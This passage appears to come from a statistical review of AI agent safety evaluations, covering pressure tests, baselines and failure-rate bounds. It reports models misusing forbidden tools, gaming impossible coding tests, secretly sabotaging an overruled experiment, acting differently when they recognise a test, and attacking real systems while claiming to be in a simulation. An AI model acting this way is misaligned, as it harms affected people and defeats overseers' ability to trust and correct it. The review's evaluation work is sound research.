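| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
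| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 65% |

Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeds the limit. A model would reach the limit only if every scenario were equally risky, which is unlikely, so pressure probably contributed to GPT-4o's increase too. For o3, extra chances alone could explain the whole increase.

Sehwag and colleagues also found evidence that the messages mattered. More than 90% of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after a pressure message, and models often cited the pressure when explaining their choice. But the study did not include neutral reminders for comparison.

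A second comparison in the same study is much cleaner, because Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool an innocuous name but kept the pressure, the number of turns and the explicit warning about the tool the same. o3's failure rate under pressure rose from 10.5% to 40.3%, and o4-mini's from 15.8% to 59.3%. This design does support the claim that models rely heavily on a tool's name. o3's original 10.5% is also a poor guide to its behaviour under pressure in general, since a new label nearly quadrupled it.

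*Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025), Scale AI's summary of the study, describes o3's 10.5% as its score under maximum pressure, but the figure includes failures at every level, even those before the first pressure message. In the scenarios where o3 failed, the average level of failure was 2.5 out of 12.

The study also claims that a model's general capability is largely unrelated to its tendency to misuse tools, based on a correlation of about 0.10. With 12 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

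### Tests that change the task or have no baseline

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* compares five models under low and high pressure on tasks such as planning trips and using websites. Under high pressure, the user's request conflicts with a rule. In one example, an agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without using a plane, but the fastest train arrives five hours late.

Each episode's score was the share of applicable rules that the agent obeyed at each step. The average score fell for all five models, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama-3-70B and 22.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because this score is not a failure rate, GPT-4o's fall from 71.1% to 54.5% could mean minor violations in most episodes or many violations in a few.

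The main results come without episode counts or confidence intervals, but the formula gives a rough upper bound on the number of episodes needed to detect each fall in score. The bound comes from treating the score as a failure rate, because scores vary most when every episode gets either 0% or 100%. Detecting GPT-4o's fall would take at most about 130 independent episodes per condition, and detecting Llama's would take at most about 3,300.

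The study attributes the lower scores to agents giving up safety to complete their tasks, but only two of the five models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, reached their goals more often under high pressure. The other three did so less often. The conflict between the rule and the task may also have lowered the scores, since an agent has more reason to break a rule that blocks its task, whether or not the request is urgent. Separating the effects of conflict and urgency would require testing the same impossible request with and without the urgent wording. The study describes one such comparison, in which the agent refused when the urgency was absent, but a single case isn't enough to establish a rate.

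Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios involving conflicting instructions, simulated tools and users who push back. A language model scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a pass. Pass rates ranged from 42.8% for Mistral Large 3 to 90.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

The test has no condition without pressure, so it measures how models behave under pressure but not how much the pressure changes their behaviour. Mistral Large 3 might have failed just as often in calm versions of the same conversations. Many scenarios also include follow-up messages that appear only if the model's first reply shows some weakness. This saves time but exposes weaker models to more pressure than stronger ones.

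The test can distinguish models whose pass rates are far apart. Petrova and Burden found significant differences between 216 of the 276 possible pairs of models, after a Bonferroni correction. But the test can't rank models with nearly equal pass rates, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, which passed 90.0% and 89.9% of scenarios. With 904 independent scenarios, each figure has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

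### When ten models move the same way

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a game where they choose internet memes to post and earn points when the memes are popular. In the pressure condition, a model had to reach a points target to stay in the game. All ten models chose harmful memes more often in this condition, and the average rate rose from about 43% to 58%, an increase of 14.83 percentage points (95% interval 10.40 to 19.26).

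Sakib and colleagues support this with a sign test, which counts only the direction of each change. All ten changes went in the same direction, which would happen about 0.2% of the time if increases and decreases were equally likely (P = 0.002). This is good evidence that the survival rule raised the rate in this game for models of this kind.

The test treats the ten models as independent, but they come from only four developers. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they may respond similarly. If each developer counts once, the result is four out of four, with a P value of 12.5%. All ten models also played the same game with the same survival rule. If something about that rule favored harmful memes, it could have affected all ten models, and testing more models in the same game would only repeat the result.

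A sign test also can't show that any particular model is sensitive to pressure. Sakib and colleagues state that all their experiments used 98 events, but many of the percentages don't fit that number. GPT-5.1 chose harmful memes 39.13% of the time without pressure and 60.87% with it. No whole number out of 98 gives either figure, but 9 out of 23 gives the first and 14 out of 23 gives the second.

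If GPT-5.1 faced only 23 events in each condition, its 22-point rise has a P value of about 0.24 in an exact test. If the events were the same in both conditions, the lowest possible P value would be 0.0625, from five events changing in the harmful direction and none in the other. The average increase across the ten models is therefore much better established than the ranking of individual models, in which GPT-5.1 had the second-largest increase.

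### Pressure with no effect or the opposite one

The main counterexample is the personal-incentive result in *GAIN*, where offering a bonus or promotion made models break a norm less often. *GAIN* tested seven models on 160 workplace dilemmas, each in a plain version and with five kinds of pressure. It ran every version five times, for 800 runs per model in each condition. The plain version is a proper baseline because the other versions differ from it only in the added pressure.

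Among the leading models, the lowest rate of norm-breaking with such an offer was 0.6%, or about five runs out of 800. All five could come from a single dilemma. If they did, counting them as one failure in 160 dilemmas gives an upper bound of about 3% for dilemmas of this kind.

Without pressure, GPT-5 passed 31.3% of the decisions to a superior and complied with the norm in at least 65.0%, so it broke the norm in at most 3.7% and also had little room to improve. Pressure had a clearer effect on how often it passed decisions to a superior, which rose to between 54% and 72%, an increase that a tester who counted only broken norms would miss.

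*GAIN* also defines failure differently from *PropensityBench*, because its norms are deliberately imperfect and breaking one is sometimes reasonable. The people who judged the same dilemmas rarely agreed on what to do. *GAIN* found that some kinds of pressure make models more cautious about bending a company policy, but this may not carry over to using a tool with severe consequences.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) compares runs of simulated economies in which nobody asked for anything unsafe with runs in which another character pressured the agent. Across five scenarios and three random seeds, pressure raised the violation rate in five of eight models and lowered it in three. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 11.4% to 9.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 29.5% to 48.1%.

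Across five rises and three falls, the average change was a rise of 7.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 14. Four of the five rises were more than 8 points, while the largest fall was 2.3 points. A sign test gives a P value of 73%, which might suggest that pressure has no effect, but the test ignores the size of the changes.

### Twenty runs of four tasks

In a very small test reported in *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four coding tasks that are impossible as stated, then sent one of eight follow-up messages. Each message had 20 runs, five per task. The model's final reply contained phrases associated with cheating in 11 of 20 runs after the "pressure" message and in none after the "calm" one.

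If the 20 runs were independent, an exact test would give a P value of about 0.015%, but they cover only four tasks. If each task counts as one observation, even the strongest possible result, four out of four, has a P value of 12.5%, so the study can't reach the usual 5% significance level for coding tasks in general.

The pressure message also told the model that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, so more runs would not separate the effect of pressure from that of permission. The messages that expressed threat and urgency without that permission produced cheating phrases in only two and three of 20 runs, too few to distinguish from zero. Usman therefore concludes that permission is a stronger trigger than stress.

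Another flaw in the score is that two of the phrases it counts, "narrow shortcut" and "visible tests", appear in the pressure message, so a model that simply repeated the message would count as cheating. A better measure is whether the code passed the tests the model could see and failed the hidden ones. This happened in three runs after the pressure message and none after the calm one, a difference with a P value of 23%.

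### Rates below 1%

Developers and government institutes sometimes report much rarer failures, usually to compare models. Anthropic's comparison of prompt injection attacks on two models was too small to tell them apart. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, describes a larger comparison. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

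The rate for Astra is 0.063%, with a 95% interval of about 0.04% to 0.09% if the flags are independent and each belongs to a different task. If both models faced the same number of tasks and had the same underlying flag rate, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 73 would occur about 0.02% of the time. Detecting a doubling requires about 71 flags in total, and the two models received 107. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials.

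This comparison involves no pressure, but it shows that a pressure test is feasible at such low rates. Detecting a doubling from 0.063% takes about 37,500 independent trials per condition, so rerunning the same 54,218 tasks with a deadline added would be enough.

The UK's AI Security Institute has published higher rates from its cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, five models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 18% if the runs are independent. These runs had a defined path to the solution and no added pressure, so these rates could serve as a baseline.

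In September 2026, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Detecting a difference that large takes only about 40 independent runs per model. How far the difference applies beyond the test depends more on how many different situations the simulations covered than on the number of runs.

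Astra's failure rate was therefore about half of Sol's in one simulation and nearly five times Sol's in another. Both results can be correct, because the tests used different tasks and counted different failures. The Institute also tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber-misuse filters switched off. Neither rate describes Astra's behaviour in general, and running either simulation ten times as long would not resolve the disagreement.

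### From the test to real use

The failure rate in deployment is an average over every situation the model meets, weighted by how often each occurs. A pressure test measures the failure rate in invented situations, usually without measuring how often similar ones occur in deployment. Suppose that one real task in 10,000 resembles a *PropensityBench* scenario, with a safe method that keeps failing and a forbidden one that works. At the average rate of 46.9%, those tasks would add about 0.005 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If the share were one in 100, they would add about 0.5 points. Running more trials would make the 46.9% more precise but would not reduce this hundredfold uncertainty, which comes entirely from the share.

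Human reviewers can remove scenarios that make no sense, but they can't establish how often the remaining ones occur in practice. Petrova and Burden had 100 people rate a sample of their scenarios. The sample scored 3.86 out of 5 for plausibility, though even a very plausible scenario can be extremely rare.

How testers find scenarios also affects the rates they measure. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for situations in which AI agents misbehave, then measured how often the behaviour recurred. In one scenario, an agent objects to an experiment at an AI company and its manager overrules it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 made a hidden change in one run, and the other ten models made none in their combined 200 runs.

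For each of those ten models, 20 clean runs give an upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate. Pooling the 200 runs lowers the bound to 1.5%, but this applies to the average of the ten models, and one model could be well above it. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on 20 runs. They also developed the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model's low rate may only mean that they had not found a version that would make it fail.

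A model may also act differently because it recognises a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 (58%) and in four of the other eight (50%). Detecting a difference of that size takes about 560 runs in each group. Even with that many runs, the comparison might mislead, because a model can suspect a test without writing so, and the runs in which it does write so may differ in other ways.

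A clean test result can be almost useless if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its test runs as tests and always behaves well in those. After 2,995 clean runs, the usual upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. But only about 300 of those runs show how the model acts when it believes the situation is real, so the bound for real use is about 1%. If the model recognises every test, the bound stays at 100% however many runs the tester adds.

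A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in deployment, because a model that believes nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. The model may still hold that belief, or at least claim to, when the situation is real.

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which four of its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, across seven runs. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

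Anthropic later reran Mythos 5 from points within that incident and edited the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but changed its behavior little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now considers the model's reasoning biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and regrets its earlier claim that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated.

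Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. In one it built afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30%.

If a model fails in 80% of runs of the right scenario, three runs have a 99% chance of revealing the problem. If it fails in 30%, ten runs have a 97% chance. Anthropic therefore needed a different scenario rather than more trials. The new exercise is also limited, because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about predicting what they would do on real systems.

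Searching records of past runs doesn't remove the problem either. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that also had internet access but that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but in most of those transcripts the model had no comparable opportunity. The relevant rate for the next misconfigured exercise is much closer to the one in the replication.

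A single run can also make a model look safer than it is. In one of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic has added exercises based on these incidents to its pre-release tests and expects that other gaps remain.
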